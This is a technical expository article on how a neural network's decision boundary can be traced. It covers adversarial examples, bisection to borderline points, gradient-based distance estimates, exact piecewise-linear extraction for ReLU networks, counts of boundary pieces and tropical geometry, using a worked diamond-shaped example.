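# Tracing a neural network's decision boundary with adversarial and borderline samples, and why the boundary resists a simple equation

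## Decision boundaries, adversarial examples and borderline points

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each class and return the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order, so the label doesn't change.

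A class's decision region is the set of inputs the classifier assigns to it, and the decision boundary separates these regions. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary as the set of points that have inputs of two different predicted classes arbitrarily close to them.

The simplest case has two classes and a linear score. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (x1, x2), and let F(x) stand for the score gap, which is the score of one class minus the score of the other. A linear classifier has

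F(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

with fixed numbers w1, w2 and b. The label depends only on the sign of F, and the boundary is the straight line F(x) = 0. The vector (w1, w2) is perpendicular to that line and gives its normal. With a thousand inputs the line becomes a flat surface of 999 dimensions, but the equation keeps its form, and a reader can still see from it how much each input counts.

A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers. F is still a single function of the input, and for two classes the boundary still lies within the set F(x) = 0, but that set can now bend, close on itself or split into separate parts. Burfitt and colleagues note that if the nonlinear functions are smooth and training starts from random weights, the two-class boundary is, with probability 1, a surface with one dimension fewer than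 the input space. Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so the boundary between two digits has 783 dimensions. ReLU units, which output max(0, z), are not smooth, and they can make the two scores equal across a whole region. For example, if F(x) = max(0, x1), the scores are equal everywhere on the half-plane x1 ≤ 0, but the label can change only along the line x1 = 0.

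### Ties that are not boundaries

With three or more classes, a point where two classes tie is on the decision boundary only if no other class scores higher. Let classes A, B and C have the scores x1, −x1 and x2. A and B tie along the whole vertical line x1 = 0. At (0, −2) both score 0 and C scores −2, so a small step to the right gives the label A and a small step to the left gives B. At (0, 2) A and B again score 0, but C scores 2, and the classifier labels every nearby input C. Only the lower half of the line therefore belongs to the decision boundary, since the upper half runs through the interior of C's region. The same is true of half of each of the other two tie lines, so the full boundary consists of three rays that meet at the origin. Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, calls such a meeting point a multiclass junction.

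Papers differ in how they define the boundary between two classes. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) include every point where the two classes' scores tie, regardless of the other classes' scores. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) and *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) also require the tied scores to be the highest of all. *Dynamics to decision* then defines the full boundary as the union of these top-score ties over all pairs of classes. The stricter definition matches the labels the network assigns, and a search that ignores it can end at a point deep inside a third class's region.

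### Three meanings of "an equation for the boundary"

It is common to hear that a neural network's boundary has no equation. Whether this is true depends on what one means by an equation, and a network small enough to check by hand makes the difference plain. It has two inputs and four ReLU units, which compute max(0, x1), max(0, −x1), max(0, x2) and max(0, −x2). The output layer adds the four results and subtracts 1. Since max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|, the score gap is

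F(x) = |x1| + |x2| − 1.

F is negative inside a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and positive outside it. The diamond's outline is the decision boundary.

The network's own equation for the boundary is F(x) = 0, where F is the network's full computation. For the diamond, the equation holds where the four max terms add up to 1. Such an equation always exists, because a network is a finite sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions. (With more than two classes, there is one for each pair, plus the condition that no third class scores higher.) The boundary therefore has a closed form in the broad sense, meaning a formula built from finitely many standard operations. For a large network, this formula contains millions of constants or more. One can check whether a point is on the boundary by putting it into F and seeing whether the result is zero. But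 the formula does not supply such points, and a reader learns almost nothing from it about the boundary's shape.

An explicit list of surfaces shows the boundary's shape. The diamond's list has four entries, one for each side, such as the segment x1 + x2 = 1 for x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0. Any ReLU network has a list like this, because the network is linear within each of many regions of input space and its boundary is flat inside each region. However, the list can get very long. A network with smooth units generally has no flat pieces to list.

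The decision boundary of a trained network usually has no short formula that a person can read. The diamond has one, |x1| + |x2| = 1, but only because the network's weights were chosen to produce it. Ordinary training does not push a network towards a boundary with a short formula, and nobody has such a formula for networks that classify photographs.

Even with a readable equation, researchers would still have to find the boundary point nearest to a given input. A formula gives this point for a straight line, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the minimisation has no closed-form solution for a network. Mickisch and colleagues call the exact distance intractable in general. Covering the space with a grid does not help either, because a grid with 100 points per axis has 100^n points in n dimensions. That is 10,000 points in two dimensions and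 100^784 for an MNIST digit. Researchers therefore collect boundary points one at a time, starting from inputs they care about.

### From an adversarial example to a borderline point

Many of these searches begin with an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently from the original. The procedure that produces it is called an attack. An attack typically alters the input using the gradient, the rates at which the scores change with each input number.

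The original and the altered input have different labels, so the straight segment between them crosses the boundary at least once. If the alteration is small, the boundary is close to the original input. The adversarial example lies past the boundary, since an attack succeeds only once the label has changed.

Attacks can change a label with tiny alterations, but random noise of similar size rarely does, and Mickisch and colleagues conclude that the boundary is near a typical image in a few directions and farther away in most others. They also used an attack to estimate the average distance from images to the boundary during training. This distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then fell, even while the test error was still improving. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples, reduced the fall considerably.

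How far past the boundary an adversarial example lies depends on the attack. *AttackBench* (2024) separates fixed-budget attacks, which search for the most confident wrong answer within a permitted distance, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest input with a wrong answer. A fixed-budget attack can therefore go past the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, give an example from a network that tells ships from planes. With a budget of 0.5, the attack returned an image 0.494 from the original, while their own search found a boundary point at 0.178. For another image, the nearest boundary point they found was 2.14 away, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 would find nothing.

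Bisection turns such an example into a point on or very near the boundary. It starts with two inputs that have different labels, finds the label of their midpoint, keeps the half of the segment whose ends have different labels, and repeats. In the diamond network, a search can run from a = (0.2, 0.1), which lies inside, to (1.2, 0.1), which lies outside. The first midpoint, (0.7, 0.1), has F = −0.2, so it is inside and replaces a as the inner end. The next, (0.95, 0.1), has F = 0.05 and becomes the outer end. The next two, (0.825, 0.1) and (0.8875, 0.1), are both inside, and the midpoints converge on the crossing at (0.9, 0.1). The twelfth midpoint is the first at which F is within 0.0001 of zero.

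A point like that twelfth midpoint is a borderline point, an input for which the scores of the two leading classes are equal to within a stated tolerance. The definition needs a tolerance because, as *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) notes of its own binary search, a finite number of halvings ends close to the boundary but not exactly on it. Karimi and colleagues, whose DeepDIG method generates borderline images, stop when the two classes' probabilities differ by less than a small threshold such as 0.0001. Their search fails if a midpoint falls into a third class. Researchers use these terms loosely. *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), for instance, uses "adversarial example" for an input at which a two-class network outputs about 0.5, which is a borderline point by the definition above.

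Bisection needs only labels, so it works even on a model whose scores and weights are hidden. Without scores, the search has to stop based on the length of the remaining segment. It finds one crossing per segment, which may not be the first if the segment crosses the boundary several times. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a single crossing on most lines between two images of different classes. Multiple crossings were more common among test images than training images.

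The crossing is usually not the nearest boundary point. In the diamond, (0.9, 0.1) is 0.70 away from a, but (0.55, 0.45), on the same edge, is only 0.495 away. The distance from an input to any crossing is therefore an upper bound on its distance to the boundary, and so is the distance to any adversarial example. Different attacks give different bounds for the same input, so Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance for each input. This tightens the bound, but the gap between it and the true distance remains unknown.

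### Estimating the distance from one gradient

The score gap does not measure distance to the boundary. Doubling the diamond network's output weights and constant doubles F everywhere but leaves the boundary where it was. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) compares the gap with the distance in image classifiers trained for robustness. In some models, the gap reflects how distance differs from class to class. In others, the correlation between gap and distance varies so much by class that the gap is a poor substitute for distance.

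Dividing by the gradient removes the problem of scale. For a linear classifier, a step of length t along the normal changes F by t times the length of the vector w, so the exact distance from x to the boundary is |F(x)| divided by that length. For a network one puts the gradient of F at x in the place of w:

estimated distance = |F(x)| / (length of the gradient of F at x).

This is a first-order estimate because it treats F as linear all the way to the boundary. At a = (0.2, 0.1), the gap is −0.7 and the gradient is (1, 1), whose length is √2, so the estimate is 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495. Here the estimate is exact because F is linear between a and the nearest edge.

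*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an early attack based on this idea. It computes the estimate for every rival class, steps towards the class with the smallest one, recomputes the gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total alteration by 2 per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary. From a, the first step is (0.35, 0.35) and lands on (0.55, 0.45). The extra 2 per cent moves the result to (0.557, 0.457), an adversarial example just outside the diamond, where F = 0.014.

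On real image networks, DeepFool's alterations were on average about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, an earlier one-step attack. They are still not minimal, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the algorithm is greedy and not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point. The shortest path from an input to a smooth boundary ends on the boundary and meets it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found that many of DeepFool's alterations went past the boundary, since they still changed the label after being shrunk by nearly a tenth, and that many met it at a slant. Adding a step that corrects the direction reduced the median alteration on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, from 0.15 to 0.10, but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

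The one-step estimate can fail more badly. Kiselev, who uses it to judge how far rounding a network's weights moves the boundary, requires the gradient to exist and be nonzero. At the centre of the diamond, the gradient does not exist. Software commonly sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, and the estimate then divides by zero, though the boundary is only 0.707 away. Burfitt and colleagues found a related problem with the gradient of the training loss. In networks trained well beyond their best test loss, this gradient was often vanishingly small far from the boundary, and an attack based on it became much less effective there.

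A fold in F between the input and the boundary also spoils the estimate. From (2, 0.5), outside the diamond, it gives a distance of 1.06 and points to (1.25, −0.25), which is not on the boundary. The nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 0), at a distance of 1.12. The error here is small, but it can be large with a smooth F that flattens out. Panahi and colleagues study two classes whose inputs form round, bell-shaped clouds of equal width, so the best boundary is flat and halfway between the centres. Let r be the signed distance from this boundary. Ideal training with the usual cross-entropy loss gives a score gap proportional to r, say αr, while ideal training with squared error on targets of +1 and −1 gives tanh(αr/2). Both gaps are zero only at r = 0, so they share a boundary. The first-order estimate is exact for αr, but for the tanh it is sinh(α|r|)/α, which is more than three times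 the true distance when α|r| = 3.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found the opposite error in their ship-and-plane network, which has smooth units. The estimated distance to the boundary was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of sometimes 20 or more for images farther away. The direction of the gradient was more reliable than the estimated distance. When they followed that direction to the boundary, the crossing was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the closest boundary point they could compute, although for 7 per cent of the images the path left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary.

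## Writing out a ReLU network's boundary piece by piece

An estimate from one gradient goes wrong when F bends between the input and the boundary. In a ReLU network, F bends only where a unit switches on or off, and is linear everywhere else. The boundary therefore consists of flat pieces, which a program can compute exactly. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) does this on a flat two-dimensional slice of input space.

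### From the weights to a linear formula

Take a network with two hidden layers. The first layer computes the sums W1 x + b1, where W1 is a matrix of weights and b1 a vector of constants, and replaces every negative sum with 0. For a particular input, a unit is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Let D1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The output of the layer is then

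h1 = D1(W1 x + b1).

The matrix D1 acts as a mask that deletes the rows of the units that are off. It depends on x, but it stays the same as long as no unit switches. The second layer has its own mask D2 and gives

h2 = D2(W2 h1 + b2) = D2 W2 D1 W1 x + D2(W2 D1 b1 + b2).

The product D2 W2 D1 W1 is a single matrix A, and the remaining term is a single vector b, so h2 = A x + b. A deeper network adds one masked matrix to the product for each layer. The output layer takes a weighted sum with weights v and constant v0, and the score gap becomes

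F(x) = v·(A x + b) + v0.

This formula holds for every input with the same pattern of on and off units. Those inputs form a linear region with flat sides, because each unit adds one linear condition on x. A first-layer unit is on where its row of W1 x + b1 is positive. A second-layer unit is on where its weighted sum of h1 is positive, and h1 is itself linear in x once the first mask is fixed.

The derivation also covers convolutions and average-pooling, because both are weighted sums. It also works for leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a small number, if that number replaces the zeros in the mask.

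### Where each piece ends

In each region, the equation F(x) = 0 describes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line. The equation applies only inside that region, so only the part of the hyperplane within the region belongs to the boundary. Humayun and colleagues state as a theorem that a two-class network's boundary is the union of these pieces over all regions. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* had already given a formula for the boundary in input space in 2019.

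The theorem needs a proviso for regions where v·A is zero, because F is constant there and defines no hyperplane. Usually the constant is nonzero, so the region contains no piece of the boundary. If the constant is zero, the two scores tie across the whole region, as they do on the half-plane x1 ≤ 0 when F = max(0, x1).

The diamond network, F(x) = |x1| + |x2| − 1, illustrates the full procedure. Its four hidden units have the weight rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the upper right quadrant, the first and third units are on, so the mask keeps their rows. The output layer adds these rows to get (1, 1), and F(x) = x1 + x2 − 1 there. The other quadrants work the same way.

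| Region | Units that are on | F(x) in the region | Piece of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | max(0, x1), max(0, x2) | x1 + x2 − 1 | from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0 | max(0, −x1), max(0, x2) | −x1 + x2 − 1 | from (0, 1) to (−1, 0) |
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | max(0, −x1), max(0, −x2) | −x1 − x2 − 1 | from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0 | max(0, x1), max(0, −x2) | x1 − x2 − 1 | from (0, −1) to (1, 0) |

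Each line has to be cut off where its formula stops applying. The line x1 + x2 = 1 passes through (1.25, −0.25), but that point lies in the lower right quadrant, where the formula is x1 − x2 − 1 and gives 0.5. This is the false boundary point that the one-gradient estimate returned for the input (2, 0.5). To find the true nearest point, one finds the closest point on each of the four segments and keeps the closest of these, which is the corner (1, 0). *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) states that the nearest-point problem is trivial inside any one region of a ReLU network. The difficulty comes from how many pieces there are and how they join.

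The hidden layer maps all four segments into a single hyperplane in the four-dimensional space of its outputs, where the four outputs add up to 1. In the input plane, the boundary folds by a right angle wherever it crosses an axis, because hidden units switch on or off there. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) similarly describes the boundary of a trained photograph classifier as one last-layer hyperplane that the earlier layers have folded many times.

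With more than two classes, each class's score is linear within a region, so any two classes tie on a hyperplane. The tie is part of the decision boundary only where no third class scores higher. This condition adds more linear inequalities, so the pieces stay flat. Humayun and colleagues omit it in some of their pictures. For VGG11, an image classifier with 200 classes, they mark every point where any two classes have equal probability, so some of the marked lines may run through areas where the network predicts a third class.

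### How SplineCam cuts up a slice

SplineCam works inside a polygon on a plane in input space. The plane often passes through three chosen images p, q and r, so its points have the form p + s(q − p) + t(r − p) for numbers s and t. Substituting this into a first-layer unit's sum gives a linear function of s and t, so the unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane.

1. It computes where the first-layer lines cross one another and the polygon's edges. It sorts the crossings along each line and joins neighbouring ones, which produces a graph of points and edges.
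2. It finds the cells of this graph. Starting from an edge on the polygon's rim, it searches for the shortest other path between the edge's two ends. The edge and the path together enclose one cell. It repeats the search from the edges on that path, using each inner edge twice, because an inner edge borders two cells.
3. It runs the centre of each cell through the layer to see which units are on, and stores the resulting A and b for that cell.
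4. It inserts A x + b into the sum of each unit in the next layer. Within the cell, that unit also switches along a straight line. The program cuts the cell along these lines as in steps 1 and 2.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 up to the last layer. The line on which the output is zero, cut off at the cell's edges, is a piece of the decision boundary.

In the diamond network, the first-layer lines are the two axes. They cut a square around the origin into four cells, and the output layer adds one boundary segment to each. If a second hidden layer contained the unit max(0, |x1| + |x2| − 1), that unit would switch on or off along the diamond's outline and cut each of the four cells in two, so there would be eight cells at the next layer.

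The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of cells. In a plane, n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 cells, or 500,501 for a thousand lines. Humayun and colleagues timed SplineCam on an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It found 132,569 cells in a square slice in 134 seconds, about a thousandth of a second per cell. The large number of inputs did not slow the run, because all the cutting happens in two dimensions. Runs with more inputs were even slightly faster, because fewer of the units' lines crossed the square.

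Deeper networks take much longer. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam needed about 7 minutes to find 1,000 regions, or 0.4 seconds per region. A five-layer convolutional network that tells Egyptian cats from tabby cats fell between the two. Three slices through it contained 60,455, 82,817 and 119,895 regions and took 5, 7.5 and 14 minutes. All these runs used a machine with eight graphics processors.

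For these tests, Humayun and colleagues replaced VGG's usual max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring values, with averages and strided convolutions "for simplicity". The theorem also covers max-pooling, because a maximum of linear functions is piecewise linear, but *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists the lack of max-pooling among the program's main limitations. The result is exact for the altered network, whose boundary can differ from the original's.

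The type of layer also changes the number of regions. On the same slice of MNIST, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and each position adds its own line.

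### What the boundary images looked like

Once the program has the segments, it can produce any number of boundary points by picking positions along them. Each position corresponds to a full image. Humayun and colleagues did this for the boundary between tops and trousers in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The images had features of both garments, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network separates the two classes well there.

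On MNIST, they looked at a convolutional network's boundary between the digits 2 and 3. Some of the images on the boundary were clearly 3s to a person, so the boundary seems to be in the wrong place. The same slice contained a real 3 that the network had labelled 2.

The MNIST result is better evidence about the network than the Fashion-MNIST one. Every point on a slice is a weighted mixture of the three images that define the slice, as Humayun and colleagues note for the cat photographs. A mixture of a top and a pair of trousers looks like both regardless of the network, so an ambiguous image on the boundary is weak evidence about the network. But the network determines which mixtures lie on the boundary, so if one of them still looks like a plain 3, the boundary is too far to one side.

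### What a slice leaves out

A slice through MNIST shows two of the input's 784 dimensions. Each piece of the full boundary is a flat surface of 783 dimensions, and the slice shows only the line segment where it crosses that piece. Pieces that the slice does not cross do not appear.

Distances to the boundary measured within the slice are therefore too long. If the boundary near a digit is flat, projecting its normal onto a randomly oriented plane through the digit preserves, on average, only 2/784 of the normal's squared length, so typically about a twentieth of its length. The boundary then appears about 20 times as far away within the plane as it is.

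A slice can also make one connected surface look like two separate curves, just as a cut across a horseshoe shows two separate ends. It may also miss the boundary entirely. When Humayun and colleagues followed the cat network through training, the boundary moved out of one of their slices between the 100th and 150th pass through the data, although the network still had a boundary elsewhere.

Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough for statistics about the regions. They cut 20 slices in random directions through each of five training photographs and measured the regions of VGG11. The areas of single regions varied 13 to 30 times as much within a slice as the average area varied from slice to slice. This is weaker support than it looks, because an average over many regions always varies less than the regions themselves. They also measured the size of the regions, not the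 position of the boundary.

### Beyond two dimensions

The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, but SplineCam's search for cells relies on a two-dimensional drawing. Balestriero and colleagues left higher-dimensional slices for future research, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still describes SplineCam as a tool for two-dimensional slices. Other programs have gone beyond two dimensions.

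*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) tracks only the corners and edges of the regions. For each unit in turn, the method evaluates the unit's sum at every corner. If the sum has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, the edge must cross the unit's switching surface. Because the sum is linear along the edge, interpolation gives the crossing exactly, while bisection, which doesn't use this linearity, only approaches it. In the diamond network, F is −1 at (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), so the boundary crosses the edge between them at its midpoint, (1, 0).

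In two dimensions, this method was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam. It also works with more than two inputs, although Berzins calls it impractical above eight. To find only the boundary, the method can discard edges that no later unit will cut. For a network representing the outline of a rabbit, this left 228 edges instead of 2,576. Many of the network's units also did not affect the outline, so Berzins could cut the network from 2,751 parameters to 589 while preserving the shape.

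Another approach is to move from one region to the next. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start in one region, work out which units' switching surfaces form its sides, and cross each side by flipping the corresponding unit. They prove that a region in d dimensions has at most 2d neighbours on average, however large the network is, so each step leads to only a few new regions. But there can be too many regions to list. In a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, Gaines and Bi gave up on a full list after 8 million regions.

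Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) made this walk much faster in *Hyperlyve*. Each region of a deeper layer lies inside exactly one region of the layer before, so many processors can work inside different regions without coordinating. For a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, their program listed 6,370,164 regions in 940 seconds on a 64-core processor. Gaines and Bi's program did not finish within an hour. On a smaller network with five inputs and 39,835 regions, their program took 8 seconds and Gaines and Bi's took 1,212 seconds. Yarbrough and colleagues use the regions to prove that control systems are stable, but setting a classifier's score gap to zero in each region would give its decision boundary.

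Yarbrough and colleagues' program also handles networks like the diamond, which break a common assumption in this field. Gaines and Bi, for example, assume that crossing a side of a region flips exactly one unit, which is true for almost all weights. In the diamond network, however, max(0, x1) and max(0, −x1) both switch at the line x1 = 0. Flipping only one of them gives a pattern that no region has, so the program flips both.

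In *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute pieces only where a question requires them, instead of listing them all. For example, to check whether the label stays the same within some distance of an image, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the gap between the scores of the image's class and the highest-scoring other class. If the lower bound is positive throughout a cell, no boundary runs through it, and the method doesn't split it further. If the upper bound is negative, the cell contains an adversarial example. Otherwise the method splits the cell along some unit's switching surface and repeats the check. If its budget runs out first, it returns "unknown".

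Because such a method needs only the region around one input, it can work with all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Duan and colleagues extracted the formula A x + b around individual test digits and matched the network's output with an average error of about one millionth. The formulas also helped predict which digits an attack could change. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.25, succeeded on all 50 digits with the steepest formulas and on 14 per cent of the 50 with the least steep.

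### Smooth units and attention

The construction depends on the mask staying constant across a region. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1 and changes only when the unit switches. The slope of a smooth unit such as tanh changes whenever its input does, so no region has a fixed A and b, and the boundary generally curves instead of breaking into flat pieces. Gaines and Bi say that their results have no immediate implications for networks with smooth units.

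One way around this is to build the network from piecewise-linear substitutes. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network that encoded its inputs with sines and cosines. They trained it with each wave approximated by five straight segments per period, which had a negligible effect on its performance. SplineCam was then exact for the network they had trained. If the segments are substituted only after training, SplineCam is exact for the substitute network but not for the original. Balestriero and colleagues point to an extension to smooth units that treats the regions probabilistically, but it does not give a list of flat pieces.

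Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a further problem because their attention layers compute weights from the input and multiply them by other quantities computed from the same input. These products are not piecewise linear, even if every other unit is a ReLU, and Duan and colleagues exclude them from their guarantees. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, show that a transformer with piecewise-linear activations remains piecewise linear if it reads only one token, the unit of text such a model processes. A lone token always has an attention weight of 1, so the products arise only when there are two or more tokens.

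A language model's boundary still has a simple exact form at the last layer, which gives each possible next token a score that is linear in the final embedding. The points where two tokens score equally therefore form a hyperplane in embedding space. Ma and Wolfinger show that these hyperplanes divide the space into one flat-sided cell per token. Expressing the boundary in terms of the input would mean working back through every attention layer. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) obtains linear regions for complete transformers, but only after replacing the smooth attention weights with a hard choice and letting a single token's vector vary while the context stays fixed.

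## How many pieces the exact description needs

Programs can list all the flat pieces of a ReLU network's boundary if the network has only a few inputs. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the list for an image classifier may be too long to write down.

### The diamond in n dimensions

With n inputs instead of two, the diamond network has 2n ReLU units, max(0, xi) and max(0, −xi) for each input, and its score gap is

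F(x) = |x1| + |x2| + … + |xn| − 1.

F is linear wherever the signs of the inputs stay the same. There are 2^n combinations of signs, and each gives one piece of the boundary. Where x1 and x3 are positive and x2 is negative, for example, the piece of the three-input diamond lies on x1 − x2 + x3 = 1. No two pieces have the same equation, so none of them can merge. Three inputs give an octahedron with 8 faces, ten inputs give 1,024 pieces, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give 2^784, or about 10^236. (Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and only one whole type of sign combination occurs there. Replacing each xi with xi − 0.5 centres the diamond on a plain grey image, and every piece then contains valid images.)

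The formula still fits on one line, and the network has only 1,568 hidden units, but nobody could write out the list.

Collecting borderline points does not solve this problem. A borderline point lies on one piece unless it is on a fold, where it lies on several, so N points away from the folds lie on at most N pieces. A billion such points on the 784-input diamond would lie on at most one piece in every 10^227.

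Someone might still guess the formula from a few dozen of the points, because the gradient of F at each one is a row of 784 ones and minus ones. But the guess could be wrong on pieces that contain none of the points, because a single extra unit can move one piece and leave almost everything else in place. For example, adding max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.99) to the two-input F moves the upper right side of the diamond from x1 + x2 = 1 to x1 + x2 = 0.995, and changes the other three sides only in tiny stretches next to two corners. With 784 inputs, a billion random borderline points would almost certainly miss a change like this. The argument is about the complete list of pieces, and does not show how closely a shorter list could approximate the boundary.

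The exponential growth is not peculiar to the diamond. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, counted the pieces for networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of d units. For almost all weights, a network of this kind that has a boundary has exactly

2^d − 2^m

pieces, where m is the number of output weights with the same sign as the output layer's constant. To see why, suppose the constant is negative. F can then reach zero only if at least one of the units that are on has a positive output weight. The 2^m combinations of units without a positive weight have no piece, and every other combination has one. For example, max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − 1 has three pieces, and max(0, x1) − max(0, x2) − 1 has two.

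Since m is at most d − 1, at least half of the 2^d regions contain a piece. A network with 784 inputs and 784 hidden units therefore has at least 2^783 pieces, although many may lie outside the range of valid pixel values.

These pieces depend heavily on one another. Vallin and colleagues proved that stretching, shearing, rotating and shifting the input space can turn any boundary of this kind into one of only d standard shapes. The shape with the most pieces, m = 0, is a convex surface. So a boundary can have an enormous number of pieces but otherwise be simple.

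### The tropical description

Tropical geometry gives a second exact description of the boundary. It replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers, and multiplication with ordinary addition, so a polynomial becomes the maximum of several linear functions. Its graph is a convex surface made of flat faces, with creases where two or more of these functions tie for the highest value.

Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that every ReLU network computes a difference g − h of two such functions. They assume whole-number weights, which costs little generality, because fractions can approximate any weights and scaling then removes the denominators. For a single unit, the conversion looks like this:

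max(0, x1 − x2) = max(x1, x2) − x2.

Deeper units work the same way. If a unit's input is a difference g − h of two convex functions, its output is max(0, g − h) = max(g, h) − h, which is also a difference of convex functions. Weighted sums preserve this form too, since a negative weight swaps the roles of g and h.

At every point on the boundary, g = h, so the highest linear function in g ties with the highest one in h. The boundary therefore lies within the creases of max(g, h). Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues proved a version of this result in *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (2020) for networks with one hidden layer and a separate score for each of two classes.

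For the two-input diamond, we can take g = |x1| + |x2| and h = 1. Since g is the maximum of x1 + x2, x1 − x2, −x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2, max(g, h) is the maximum of five linear functions. The constant 1 is the highest inside the diamond, and one of the other four is the highest outside it. The creases therefore include the diamond's outline. They also include the parts of the two axes outside the diamond, where two of the four functions tie but the label does not change. With n inputs there are n·2^(n−1) of these extra creases. For 784 inputs they outnumber the boundary's pieces by 392 to 1.

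*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) gives a rule for separating the two kinds of crease. Barring special coincidences, a crease belongs to the boundary if one of the tied functions comes from g and the other from h. The method turns each linear function a1·x1 + a2·x2 + b into the point (a1, a2, b). The diamond's five functions become the corners of a pyramid, with g's four functions at the base and h's constant at the top. Each of the four sloping edges joins a point of g to the point of h and corresponds to one side of the diamond. The four base edges correspond to the extra creases along the axes.

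The extra creases also depend on how one splits F into g and h. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar note in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks* (2024) that this split is not unique. Adding |x1 − x2| to both g and h leaves F unchanged but produces a new crease along the whole diagonal x1 = x2, including the part inside the diamond.

None of this shortens the list, since g for the 784-input diamond is a maximum of 2^784 linear functions. But a short rule can generate all of them. Alfarra and colleagues showed that for one hidden layer, the solid that corresponds to the creases is the convex hull of two zonotopes. A zonotope is a sum of line segments, which here come from the network's weights. For the diamond, the zonotope of g is a 784-dimensional cube, which has 2^784 corners but is the sum of only 784 segments. Alfarra and colleagues also pruned the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16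 while preserving this geometry, and reached a pruning rate of 90 per cent with a marginal loss of accuracy.

### How hard it is to count

Even if the list is too long to write out, it might be possible to calculate its length. Researchers have mostly counted linear regions instead of boundary pieces. The number of regions is an upper limit on the number of pieces, because each on/off pattern of the units allows at most one piece.

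In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature. The table gives the region counts for the two-input diamond network and for one of their examples, a six-unit network that computes max(−x2, min(0, −x1)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Diamond | Example |
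|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same on/off pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 9 | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, leaving out lines, points and other thin sets | 4 | 5 |
| Convex region | One cell of the smallest division into convex cells on which the network is linear | 4 | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest connected open set on which one linear formula holds | 4 | 3 |
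| Closed connected region | The same with closed sets, which thin strips can join together | 4 | 3 |
| Affine region | All full-dimensional parts with the same linear formula, connected or not | 4 | 3 |

The diamond has nine activation regions, which are the four quadrants, the four half-axes and the origin. The half-axes and the origin have their own patterns because both units of a pair are off when their input is 0.

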